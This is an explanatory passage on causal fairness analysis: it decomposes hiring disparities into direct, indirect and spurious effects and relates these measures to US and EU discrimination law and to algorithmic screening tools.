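The reversal looks odd, and critics have called it a defect. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, traces it to interaction between the attribute and the mediator. Here the employer rewards experience less in women, so the same loss of experience costs 8 points for people judged as men and 4 for people judged as women. One can keep both effects in the forward direction by adding a term for the interaction: −12 − 8 + 4 = −16. The +4 is the amount by which the direct effect changes, from −12 to −8, when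 men's experience gives way to women's. (The paper's formula has this term with the opposite sign, which would give −24.)

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a finer breakdown, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which also splits the natural direct effect into the controlled effect at a reference level of the mediator and a part due to interaction. With "no experience" as the reference level, the controlled part is 0 and the interaction part is −12, so the whole direct effect comes from the employer undervaluing women's experience. With "experience" as the reference level, the parts would be −20 and +8, so this breakdown also depends on a choice, that of the reference level.

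Direct and indirect effects can also sum to less than the total effect. In Pearl's 2014 paper, a training programme raises students' pass rate by 46 points. Its direct effect is 32 points and its indirect effect, through extra homework, is 3.5. The other 10.5 points require both the programme and the homework it encourages. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an extreme case from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero although the treatment works.

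Some researchers avoid the mismatch by defining the indirect effect along the bottom row, as Rajamanickam (2026) does for mortgage decisions in *Decomposing Discrimination*. In the hiring example, this definition gives −4, which adds to the direct effect of −12 to make the total. Pearl objects that this indirect effect is redundant, because it is just the total minus the direct effect, and hard to compare with the direct effect, because the two apply under different conditions. Both definitions are arithmetically sound, but readers need to know whether "the indirect effect" is −8 or −4. Papers sometimes mislabel the direct effect. *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) fixes the mediator at a value m, calls the result the natural direct effect and adds it to an indirect effect to get the total. With interaction, that sum generally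 does not equal the total.

### Whose experience stays fixed

So far men have been the baseline. With women as the baseline, the natural direct effect compares people judged as men with people judged as women when both have the experience they would have had as women:

NDE(a1→a0) = E[Y(a0, M(a1))] − E[Y(a1)] = 46 − 38 = +8

The sign changes because the comparison now runs from women to men. The size falls from 12 to 8 because fewer people have the experience that the employer undervalues in women. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the direct effect "pure" when the mediator takes its baseline value and "total" when it takes its value under the other condition. From men to women, the pure direct effect in the example is −12 and the total direct effect is −8.

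An auditor could therefore attribute either 75% (12 of 16 points) or 50% (8 of 16) of the gap to direct discrimination, using the same data and the same causal model. If the employer judged women's applications as it judges men's, it would hire 8 more of every 100 women who apply, which is the natural figure for estimating how many jobs women have lost. If it judged men's applications as it judges women's, it would hire 12 fewer of every 100 men, which measures how much men gain from the present arrangement.

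The choice also matters for predicting the effect of a reform. Pearl considers a ban on asking applicants about their sex, assuming that employers have no other clue to it. Any remaining gap would then be an indirect effect. In the example, the gap of 16 points would fall to 8 if the employer applied its present standard for men to everyone, but to 4 if it applied its present standard for women. If women acquired men's experience while the employer kept its separate standards, the gap would fall to 12. Applying the men's standard to everyone and equalizing experience would together remove all 16 points, although separately they would remove only 8 and 4.

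Sometimes discrimination shows up under only one of the baselines. Suppose an employer hires 20% of women who have taken a career break and 50% of all other applicants, and that 30% of women and no men have taken one. The employer then hires 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41% of women, 9 points fewer than men. With men as the baseline, nobody has a career break, so the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is also zero, since a break would not count against anyone judged as a man. With women as the baseline, the direct effect is 50 − 41 = 9 points, which is the whole gap. The aspirin patient's case is similar, and such cases are a good reason to report both versions.

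### Why linear models hide the choice

None of these distinctions matters in a linear model without interaction. Take

M = αA + U_M

Y = βA + γM + U_Y

Changing A from 0 to 1 with M fixed at any value m adds β to Y, so the controlled direct effect is β for every m. The natural direct effect is also β, and changing A from 1 to 0 instead only reverses its sign. The indirect effect is αγ, and the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect, β + αγ. For decades, researchers who worked with such models could speak of "the" direct effect without saying which one they meant.

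Adding a product term, δAM, to the second equation makes the definitions give different effects. The controlled direct effect becomes β + δm, and the natural direct effect becomes β + δE[M(a0)] or, with the other group's mediators, β + δE[M(a1)]. The hiring rates in the example follow 0.3 + 0.4M − 0.2AM, so β is 0 and δ is −0.2. Average experience is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, so the natural direct effects are −12 and −8 percentage points, as before.

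If equal numbers of men and women apply, an ordinary regression of hiring on sex and experience, without the product term, gives a coefficient for sex of −10 points. Multiplying the coefficient for experience by the gap in experience gives an indirect effect of −6 points. These add up to exactly −16 points, but the output does not show that the penalty is 20 points for experienced women and zero for the rest.

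Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction is zero and using the simpler decomposition if the test does not reject that hypothesis. This is reasonable with plenty of data, but in a small sample the test can easily miss an interaction that matters.

Others build an average into the definition. Di Stefano and colleagues correct each group's training outcomes by half of the controlled effect, in opposite directions. In the hiring example, this would raise women's rate from 38% to 42% and lower men's from 54% to 48%. The remaining gap of 6 points is the average of the two indirect effects, 8 and 4. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) also defines effects that only change sign when the direction reverses, and therefore add up to the total. It extends them to attributes with several ordered values by summing over the steps. Such averages simplify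 the accounting, but the average direct effect of −10 points measures neither the jobs women lose nor the advantage men have.

A more radical alternative changes what it means to suppose the attribute had been different. The natural direct effect overrides the equation for A and keeps each person's background factors U. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) leaves the equations intact and looks for different background factors that would have produced the other value of A and the same value of the mediator. In one of its examples, the natural direct effect is 1 but the backtracking direct effect is 13/20, because a background factor that raises the outcome averages 1/2 in the actual circumstances and 3/20 in the alternative ones. This is a drawback for an auditor, since the backtracking effect would combine the employer's response to sex with the effect of a change in other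 circumstances.

### When an average of zero hides discrimination

Natural direct effects are averages over people, so opposite effects can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup where half of the applicants are younger and half are older. Among younger applicants, women are 20 percentage points less likely to get a job than comparable men. Among older applicants, men are 20 percentage points less likely to get one than comparable women. The natural direct effect is ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0, although sex affects every applicant's chances. Computing the effect separately for each age group reveals both penalties. The counterfactual direct effect, which is an average over women only, reveals some discrimination because the women in the example tend to be younger.

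A natural direct effect can mislead even when individual effects only partly cancel. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) presents an imaginary table of twelve applicants that includes their counterfactual outcomes. Two of them would lose the job through the direct effect of being a woman and one would gain it, so the natural direct effect is −1/12, the same value as if one applicant lost the job and none gained it.

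One remedy is to require a direct effect of zero in every case, not just on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) counts an AI system as intending to avoid direct discrimination only if the direct gap is zero in every context and for every decision. Another remedy is to report effects for subgroups. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), a study of race and intensive care, estimates direct effects separately for four age groups. Either approach would reveal the startup's discrimination.

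A controlled effect is an average, so it can be zero in every subgroup even when the attribute changes the outcome for some people. In the hiring example, the controlled effect without experience is zero. It would still be zero if each person's impressions as a man and as a woman were independent, as in the earlier alternative equations, but 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of inexperienced applicants would then get the job only as men, and another 21% only as women.

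## The counterfactual direct effect and the breakdown of a group disparity

In the hiring example, the whole 16-point disparity is an effect of sex, because the men and women who apply differ only in their sex and its consequences. Real groups of applicants usually differ in other ways too, and then part of the disparity between them is not an effect of the protected attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, define direct, indirect and spurious effects that together account for the entire disparity.

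Now suppose that hiring in the example also depends on age. The earlier hiring rates apply only to applicants under 40. Among applicants over 40, the employer hires 80% of those with experience and 40% of those without, regardless of sex. At every age, 60% of men and 40% of women have experience. But 60% of the male applicants are over 40, compared with 20% of the female applicants. Assume that sex does not cause this difference, so age is a confounder, Z.

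Among applicants under 40, the employer hires 54% of men and 38% of women, as before. Among those over 40, it hires 64% of men and 56% of women. The overall rates are 0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 64 = 60% for men and 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 56 = 41.6% for women, a disparity of −18.4 points.

### Effects within an actual group

The three effects are

DE(a0→a1 | a) = E[Y(a1, M(a0)) | A = a] − E[Y(a0) | A = a]

IE(a0→a1 | a) = E[Y(a0, M(a1)) | A = a] − E[Y(a0) | A = a]

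SE(a0→a1) = E[Y(a0) | A = a1] − E[Y(a0) | A = a0]

The counterfactual direct effect (DE) and indirect effect (IE) are the natural effects described earlier, averaged only over people whose actual attribute is a. These people keep their own confounders, since changing the attribute does not change those. The counterfactual spurious effect (SE) compares the two actual groups under the same hypothetical attribute. In the example, it compares how the female applicants would have fared as men with how the male applicants fared. Everyone in this comparison has the experience and treatment of a man, so the groups differ only in age.

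Restricting the average to one group matters because the employer undervalues experience only in women under 40, and most of the female applicants are under 40 while most of the male applicants are not. The direct effect of being judged as a woman, with men's experience, is −12 points for applicants under 40 and zero for older ones. It averages −9.6 points among the women and −4.8 among the men. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the natural direct effect is −7.2 points, which is correct for the applicants as a whole but not for either sex separately.

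The startup from the last section, where penalties for younger women and older men cancelled out, is a more extreme case. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that the women there would be 3.6 percentage points more likely to get the job if the company judged them as men. About 59% of them are young and would gain 20 points, while the other 41% would lose 20. By the same arithmetic, the men would gain 3.6 points from being judged as women.

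### The causal explanation formula

To break down the disparity, start with the men's hiring rate and change one thing at a time until it becomes the women's rate.

| Age | Experience | Judged as | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | Men's | Men | 60% |
| Women's | Men's | Men | 56% |
| Women's | Women's | Men | 48% |
| Women's | Women's | Women | 41.6% |

The steps are −4 points for age, −8 for experience and −6.4 for the employer's treatment of women. In symbols, the derivation adds and subtracts the two middle rows:

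E[Y | a1] − E[Y | a0]

= (E[Y(a0) | a1] − E[Y(a0) | a0]) + (E[Y(a0, M(a1)) | a1] − E[Y(a0) | a1]) + (E[Y(a1) | a1] − E[Y(a0, M(a1)) | a1])

= SE(a0→a1) + IE(a0→a1 | a1) − DE(a1→a0 | a1)

The first line equals the second because a woman's actual outcome is her outcome under a1, and a man's is his outcome under a0. Zhang and Bareinboim call the result the causal explanation formula. The direct effect has a minus sign because it measures the change from judging the female applicants as women to judging them as men, which would raise their hiring rate by 6.4 points.

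One can also change the treatment first, then experience and then age, which gives

E[Y | a1] − E[Y | a0] = DE(a0→a1 | a0) − IE(a1→a0 | a0) − SE(a1→a0)

The rate then falls from 60% to 55.2%, 48.8% and finally 41.6%, so the direct part is now −4.8 points, the indirect part −6.4 and the spurious part −7.2. The direct part makes up 26% of the disparity in this order and 35% in the other. In linear models without interactions, both orders give the same three parts.

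### Estimating the parts from records

Under the standard fairness graph, one can estimate the direct part from ordinary records:

DE(a0→a1 | a) = Σ over z, m of [P(y | a1, m, z) − P(y | a0, m, z)] · P(m | a0, z) · P(z | a)

The bracket compares the hiring rates of women and men of the same age and experience. The next factor weights each comparison by how common that experience is among men of that age, and the last factor weights it by how common that age is in the group under study. In the example, the bracket is zero except for experienced applicants under 40, where it is 50 − 70 = −20 points. For the female applicants, the result is −20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −9.6 points, as before.

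The formulas for the other two parts have the same structure:

IE(a0→a1 | a) = Σ P(y | a0, m, z) · [P(m | a1, z) − P(m | a0, z)] · P(z | a)

SE(a0→a1) = Σ P(y | a0, m, z) · P(m | a0, z) · [P(z | a1) − P(z | a0)]

In each formula, the bracket contains the only thing that differs between the groups: decisions in the first, mediators in the second and confounders in the third. The formulas replace every counterfactual with the observed rates of comparable people, which is valid only if the graph is right and the records contain such people.

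Zhang and Bareinboim's main example, a hypothetical lawsuit over religious discrimination, fails the second condition. A company hires every applicant with higher education and nobody else. Education makes people less religious, and believers tend to live near religious institutions, so education is a confounder and location a mediator. The company therefore hires believers less often than non-believers, and a rejected applicant sues. The direct and indirect effects of religion are both zero, and the spurious effect accounts for the whole observed disparity. An expert who measured only causal effects would find none and could not explain the disparity.

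The paper gives the disparity as 1 when describing the case and as −1 in the simulation. Under its equations, every non-believer has higher education and no believer does, so the company hires all the non-believers and none of the believers. The disparity, defined as the believers' hiring rate minus the non-believers', is therefore −1.

Those equations also make the direct effect impossible to estimate, because the formula requires comparing believers and non-believers with the same education, and no believer has the same education as any non-believer. A company that rejected every believer and hired everyone else would have produced the same records.

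The problem does not arise in a less extreme version of the example, where 80% of non-believers and 20% of believers have higher education. The disparity is then 20 − 80 = −60 points. The company treats believers and non-believers with the same education alike, so every bracket in the direct formula is zero and the spurious effect is −60 points. These records support the company's defence, which the records in the original example cannot do.

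### A disparity near zero

Direct discrimination can also exist without a disparity. In another of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, a sample of 5,000 simulated people had a disparity of 0.0088 and a direct effect of −0.8106. The true values, calculated from the equations, are 0 and −0.8. Both groups receive the favourable decision 90% of the time. Changing a person's attribute while leaving the mediator alone reverses the decision, so the rate falls to 10%. Changing only the mediator also reverses the decision, so the two reversals cancel when the mediator changes with the attribute.

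No real employer behaves like this, but a milder cancellation could happen. If women had more experience than men but the employer penalized them for being women, the advantage and the penalty could offset each other and leave hiring rates equal.

The estimating formula would not have given the correct direct effect in this simulation, because a hidden factor influences every variable. Zhang and Bareinboim instead simulated an experiment in which they recorded each person's natural attribute and then assigned one at random. Nobody could run this experiment on real people, because religion can't be randomly assigned.

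### Using the parts to predict reforms

Zhang and Bareinboim also use the formula to compare policies. In their logistic example, the probability of a favourable decision is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Their results correspond to a score of 0 for the baseline group. For the other group, confounding adds 1 to the score, the mediator 0.25 and the direct path 0.5. The parts are:

- Spurious: 0.2311
- Indirect: 0.0462
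- Direct: 0.0747

The direct, indirect and spurious parts sum to the disparity of 0.3520. The paper's printed sum swaps the first two values, but its policy results confirm the assignment used here. Removing the direct, indirect or spurious part leaves a disparity of 0.2773, 0.3057 or 0.1209 respectively, so the paper recommends eliminating the spurious part.

However, subtracting one part from the total disparity does not always predict what a reform would do. If confounding disappeared, the second group's score would be 0.75 and the disparity would be 0.179, not the 0.121 that subtraction gives. The logistic curve is steeper near zero, so the mediator and the direct path have larger effects without confounding. Subtraction gives the right answer for the direct part because it was the last step in the breakdown. The recommended policy remains the best of the three.

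Zhang and Bareinboim apply the same arithmetic to affirmative action. If the employer in the age example stopped undervaluing women's experience, a 12-point disparity would remain because of age and experience. A direct preference for women worth up to 12 points would narrow that disparity, and a larger one would put men behind. They propose the range from 0 to 12 points as a quantitative version of the US requirement that affirmative action be "narrowly tailored". The range limits the size of a preference but does not establish whether the law allows one.

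### What zero and non-zero results establish

Plečko and Bareinboim ask when a measure calculated from data shows that a particular causal path exists. In their framework, a direct path exists if the protected attribute appears in the equation for the decision, however small its influence. They call a measure admissible for a path if it is always zero when the path is absent, so a non-zero value shows that the path exists. The natural and counterfactual direct effects are admissible for the direct path, but the group disparity is not, because confounders or mediators can produce a disparity without a direct path.

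An admissible measure can be zero even when the path exists, as the natural direct effect is in the startup example. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than a second if the second is zero whenever the first is. Narrowing the group, as in the startup example, generally makes a measure more powerful.

Measuring the effect within narrower groups can also help a defendant. In a second startup example, women with less than 20 years of education face a 10-point penalty and other women face none. The average direct effect is about 9 points, but the company could truthfully say that it does not discriminate among the most highly educated applicants.

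Data usually cannot identify the most powerful measures. Under the standard fairness graph, records identify the direct effect for the population as a whole, for each sex and for each value of the confounders. They generally do not identify it for individuals or for people with a given mediator value or outcome. For example, the rejected woman's chance of being hired as a man depended on the choice of equations.

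### Berkeley, COMPAS and census earnings

Plečko and Bareinboim use the 14-point gap in admissions at Berkeley to show why the cause of a disparity cannot be identified from its size alone. In the equations given earlier, the whole gap comes from men applying more often to science departments. In a second set, the university ignores the department and gives men a 14-point advantage, so the gap is the same size but entirely direct. Admission rates by department would distinguish the two sets, since the rates differ between departments only in the first. Both sets are illustrations, not estimates from Berkeley's records.

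Plečko and Bareinboim estimated the parts of the pay gap in 2018 US census data on government employees, where men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treated age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and information about the job as mediators. To avoid choosing a direction, they averaged the effects of changing women to men and men to women.

| Part of the earnings gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
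|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The parts sum to $13,431, which is close to the rounded gap. The paper's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the negative figure makes sense only if it is added. On that reading, differences in age, race and nationality slightly reduce the gap.

They take the direct part as evidence of disparate treatment, meaning that employers paid women less because they were women. The estimate is large compared with its margin of error, but that margin covers only sampling error. The estimate also includes any effect of sex through mediators that the census did not record, such as how hard people bargain.

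For COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, they tested three standard methods for equalizing predictions between groups. Each method greatly reduced the disparity, but direct, indirect and spurious effects remained. They also prove that, for linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, the most accurate linear predictor with no group disparity will almost never have all three effects equal to zero. The constraint applies only to their sum, so one effect can offset another.

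### How a predictor can amplify a direct effect

A protected attribute can have a larger direct effect on decisions made with a model than it had on the past decisions used to train that model. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model that uses only the applicant's sex will correctly estimate the probability of being hired as 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men. If the company then hires everyone with a probability of at least 0.5, it will hire every man and no women, and the disparity will grow from 2 percentage points to 100.

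Under the standard fairness graph, the most accurate probability score provably has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the outcome it predicts. Any further effect comes from converting scores into yes-or-no decisions. For each person, this further effect is measured as the decision (0 or 1) minus the score, and its group average can be broken down along the same three paths.

A threshold can reduce or amplify a direct effect. In the original hiring example, an accurate model would give experienced men a score of 0.7, experienced women 0.5 and everyone else 0.3. With a threshold of 0.45, it would recommend everyone with experience, and the direct effect would be zero. With a threshold of 0.6, it would recommend only experienced men, and the natural direct effect would grow from −12 to −60 points.

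The direct effect on a thresholded decision depends on how many people the attribute directly moves across the threshold. In Plecko and Bareinboim's example, the attribute adds α to the score, a mediator (the person's qualification) adds β times its value, and the threshold is one half. They find that the threshold increases the direct effect from α to α/β. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the effect doubles, because the attribute lowers the qualification a person needs from 0.8 to 0.7 and a tenth of people fall between those values. This result requires qualifications to be spread evenly over a range, but the paper describes the mediator as having a PhD or not. Nobody would then fall between 0.7 and 0.8, and the threshold would remove the direct effect.

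They also compared COMPAS scores with whether people reoffended within two years. The direct effect of race on recorded reoffending was not statistically different from zero, but its direct effect on the score was. Assuming no hidden confounding, the effect on the score therefore did not simply reflect an effect on recorded reoffending. Converting the scores into decisions at a threshold of 50% added a further direct effect. A small minority of people accounted for most of the direct effect.

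In *CausalFairnessInAction*, a software library for such audits, Mahajan fitted new models to standard datasets and broke down the disparities in their predictions. A model of reoffending trained on the COMPAS data classified Black people as high-risk 32.6 percentage points more often than white people. The direct part was 15.4 points, the indirect part 7.1 and the spurious part 10.1. In a model of who earns over $50,000, the direct effect accounted for 16.5 points of a 20.3-point gap between men and women. These figures describe the fitted models, not how courts or employers treat people.

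Mahajan's results for law-school grades are inconsistent. The model's predictions were 0.98 higher for white students than for Black students, and 0.55 of this gap was direct and 0.43 indirect. Yet changing a student's race altered the prediction by only 0.001 on average, and the paper concludes that the model is counterfactually fair. It attributes the contrast to the difference between individual and group fairness. But the analysis assumes no confounders, so the average individual change should equal the total effect, about 0.98.

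A low score can harm people when a model allocates something they need. Plecko and Bareinboim analysed records from a Boston intensive care unit, using a model that reserves the closest monitoring for the half of patients at highest risk of dying or staying longer than ten days. The direct effect of race made Black patients less likely than white patients to get this care, and the threshold for selecting patients increased the difference. The indirect and spurious effects worked in the opposite direction, so the overall disparity understates the direct effect. The researchers argue that when regulators allow a model to reproduce an existing disparity along some path, such as one justified by business necessity, they should also specify whether the model's threshold may enlarge that disparity.

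## The "everything else the same" question in discrimination law

US employment law separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens one group more without adequate justification, such as business necessity. Auditors usually take the direct effect as the formal counterpart of disparate treatment, because both concern whether a decision would change if the person's protected attribute were different and the rest of their record stayed the same.

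Pearl supports the match with a sentence from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. The court said that the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of another race, age, sex, religion or national origin "and everything else had been the same". In the notation used here, changing the employee's race means setting A to its other value, and keeping "everything else" the same means leaving the mediators M as they were. Plečko and Bareinboim start from a similar legal formula, that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would not have suffered the same fate.

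*Carson* is a weak authority for a definition, and the Supreme Court is a better source for the counterfactual test. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) notes that legal scholars do not consider the decision significant or influential, although counterfactual framings are common in conservative readings of equal protection. Pearl also overstates what the law requires. He writes that defendants must prove that sex and race do not directly influence hiring, but in US disparate-treatment cases the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff. He adds that the effect of qualifications on hiring is not a target of litigation, but disparate-impact suits are often about that effect.

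### What *Bostock* changes and what it keeps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on but-for causation, under which a factor is a cause if changing it alone would change the outcome. An event can have many but-for causes, so an employer cannot escape liability by citing another factor that contributed to its decision.

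In the opinion's example, two employees are both attracted to men and, as the employer sees them, differ only in sex. The employer fires the man and keeps the woman. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the two also differ in sexual orientation, and that the man should instead be compared with a woman attracted to women.

| | Sex | Attracted to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired employee | Man | Men | Fired |
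| Majority's comparator | Woman | Men | Kept |
| Dissent's comparator | Woman | Women | Fired |

The majority's comparison is the natural direct effect for one person, with attraction as the mediator. The dissent's is a direct effect with orientation as the mediator, and it is zero. Both describe the same employer and policy, and personnel data cannot show which variable belongs in the graph. The majority chose between them by reading the statute. It reasoned that nobody can apply a rule against gay employees without considering sex, because sex is part of the definition of "gay".

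The Court applied the same reasoning to an employer who never learns an applicant's sex. The opinion imagines an application form with a box for applicants to tick if they are homosexual. In a causal graph, sex would affect this employer's hiring only through the ticked box, so its direct effect would be zero if the box is treated as a mediator, but the Court would still find discrimination because of sex.

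### An individual question and an average answer

A but-for question concerns the person who lost the job, while a natural direct effect averages over everyone. Suppose an employer fires all gay employees, who make up 5% of its men and 5% of its women. The total effect of sex on firing is zero. If the employer judged the men as women but their attractions stayed the same, the 95% who are attracted to women would lose their jobs, so the natural direct effect is 95 − 5 = 90 percentage points. That figure is correct, but it mostly reflects straight men whom the employer never fired. The lawsuit is about the 5% who were fired, all of whom would have kept their jobs if they had been judged as women.

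In the original hiring example, the employer hires 70% of experienced men and 50% of experienced women. An experienced woman whom the employer rejected wants to know whether she would have got the job as a man. Under the equations given for that example, the chance is 40%. If the impression she makes as a woman is independent of the impression she would make as a man, it is 70%. The hiring rates alone are consistent with any chance from 40% to 100%. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and 40% is below that threshold while 70% is above it, even though both models fit the same records perfectly.

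Courts seldom have to decide a case on hiring rates alone. They may also have an email or a manager's testimony that shows why the employer rejected a particular applicant, which averages do not show.

Averages can also hide discrimination. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company refused to hire women with pre-school children but hired men with them. Women made up 75 to 80% of the people it hired for the job, so it showed no general bias against them. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers. An auditor would find the discrimination by computing the controlled direct effect among parents of pre-school children, but could easily miss it in an average over all applicants.

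### Intent, mixed motives, stereotypes and proxies

Disparate treatment requires intent, which measuring a causal effect does not establish. A model can learn a direct effect of race from past decisions without anyone intending it to. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents such knowledge is not enough to show intent.

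Discrimination can be intentional without being malicious. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, and said it was protecting their future children. The Supreme Court treated the policy as disparate treatment because it classified workers by sex. By the same reasoning, an employer that knowingly gives its model sex as an input would have trouble defending itself by citing good motives. The law is uncertain when a model has reconstructed the attribute from other data and nobody has noticed.

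Legal liability can also differ from the direct effect when an employer has two sufficient reasons for a rejection. Suppose it rejects all women and also everyone without experience. A woman without experience would still have been rejected if she were a man, so for her the direct effect is zero. But since 1991, Title VII has made an employer liable if sex was a motivating factor, even if there were others. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable but doesn't have to pay damages or hire her. Claims under the federal age-discrimination statute do require but-for causation, so the formal test fits them better.

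Stereotyping is easier to accommodate, provided that the auditor chooses the mediators carefully. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), partners at an accounting firm faulted Ann Hopkins for being aggressive, and one advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. If only her sex changes and her behaviour stays the same, the criticism disappears, which is a direct effect of sex. But if the firm's records contained an "interpersonal skills" score awarded by the same partners, an auditor who held that score fixed would also hold fixed the stereotyping it reflects, and might find no direct effect.

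Proxies cause the most trouble for automated decisions. At a hearing in *Mobley*, Judge Rita Lin posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college and doesn't tell the employers who use it. The tool would also reject a white graduate of that college, so the direct effect of race is zero if college is treated as a mediator. Lin nevertheless discussed the hypothetical as intentional discrimination, and worried that nobody would be liable if the law did not cover vendors.

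The same path from the attribute to the decision can be lawful or unlawful depending on why the employer uses it. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights vested. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not in itself age discrimination, even though older workers tend to have more of them. The firing would be age discrimination if the company had used pension status as a stand-in for age. An employer that did this and one that acted on years of service alone would have the same causal graph and could have the same records.

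### Why a zero direct effect does not answer a disparate-impact claim

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about diploma and test requirements that excluded many more Black than white workers and had no demonstrated connection to the jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparate impact, provided the employer refuses to adopt it.

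The screening model described earlier recommends every applicant with experience and nobody else. Sex has no direct effect on its output, but the model recommends 60% of men and 40% of women. The women's rate is two thirds of the men's, which is below the four-fifths ratio that federal guidelines of 1978 use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. Proving that the direct effect is zero would defeat a claim that the model treats women differently, but it is irrelevant to a disparate-impact claim because the plaintiff already accepts that the model applies one rule to everybody.

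The employer would have to defend the rule itself by showing that people with experience do the job better. Suppose the employer shows this, and the plaintiff responds by proposing a skills test that predicts performance equally well and that 55% of men and 50% of women pass. The disparity would fall from 20 percentage points to 5. This comparison measures the practice's effect on the disparity by changing the practice and keeping the applicants the same, whereas a direct effect is measured by changing the applicant under the same practice. Plečko and Bareinboim cite the "strong causal connection" that courts require between practice and disparity as a reason to use causal models. It is a good reason, but the model has to include the practice as a variable that can be changed, and the standard fairness graph doesn't.

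Disparate impact also covers disparities that are not effects of the protected attribute. In the version of the hiring example that includes age, 4 points of the disparity were spurious because they arose only from the employer's preference for older applicants and the fact that the women were younger. A court hearing a disparate-impact claim would have no reason to exclude those points, since the preference burdens women whatever the reason they are younger.

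Plečko and Bareinboim account for business necessity by letting the analyst exclude the part of a disparity that passes through justified variables and count the rest as discriminatory. This captures the doctrine's main idea but omits the search for a less harmful alternative. Even when a variable such as experience is relevant to the job, a particular way of using it can be unnecessary.

### Direct discrimination and comparators in the European Union

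EU law draws a similar distinction in directives covering race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably on a protected ground than another person "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Employers can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, though the exceptions for age are wider.

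In EU law, the words "would be" permit a hypothetical comparator, and a claimant need not prove intent. Both features make the direct effect a closer match for EU direct discrimination than for US disparate treatment. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. This burden of proof is closer to Pearl's description than the US one is.

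Some cases still do not fit the formula. In *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no men applied. An auditor who tried to change her sex while holding pregnancy fixed would have nobody to compare her with. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in a Bulgarian town had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at a reachable height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district complained. She was not Roma, and her meter would have been just as high whatever her ethnicity, but the Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination.

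A separate dispute concerns how much of the complainant's life the comparator should share. Álvarez and Ruggieri discuss it in *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) with the example of Clara, a researcher and mother who is denied tenure with 12 publications. Mike also has 12 and is denied tenure, so her claim fails if he is the comparator. Vincent has 18 and gets tenure. If Clara published about six fewer papers because of motherhood, Vincent resembles the man she would have been, and the comparison supports her claim. Using Mike amounts to measuring a direct effect, while using Vincent amounts to measuring a total effect, as counterfactual fairness does. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that auditors should recognise that they are choosing between these comparisons, but do not claim that Vincent is the better choice. They also stress that statistical tests can provide only initial evidence of discrimination,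 which the other side may rebut. They criticise the literature on structural causal models, including Plečko and Bareinboim's framework, for not explaining how its results could serve as legal evidence.

### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

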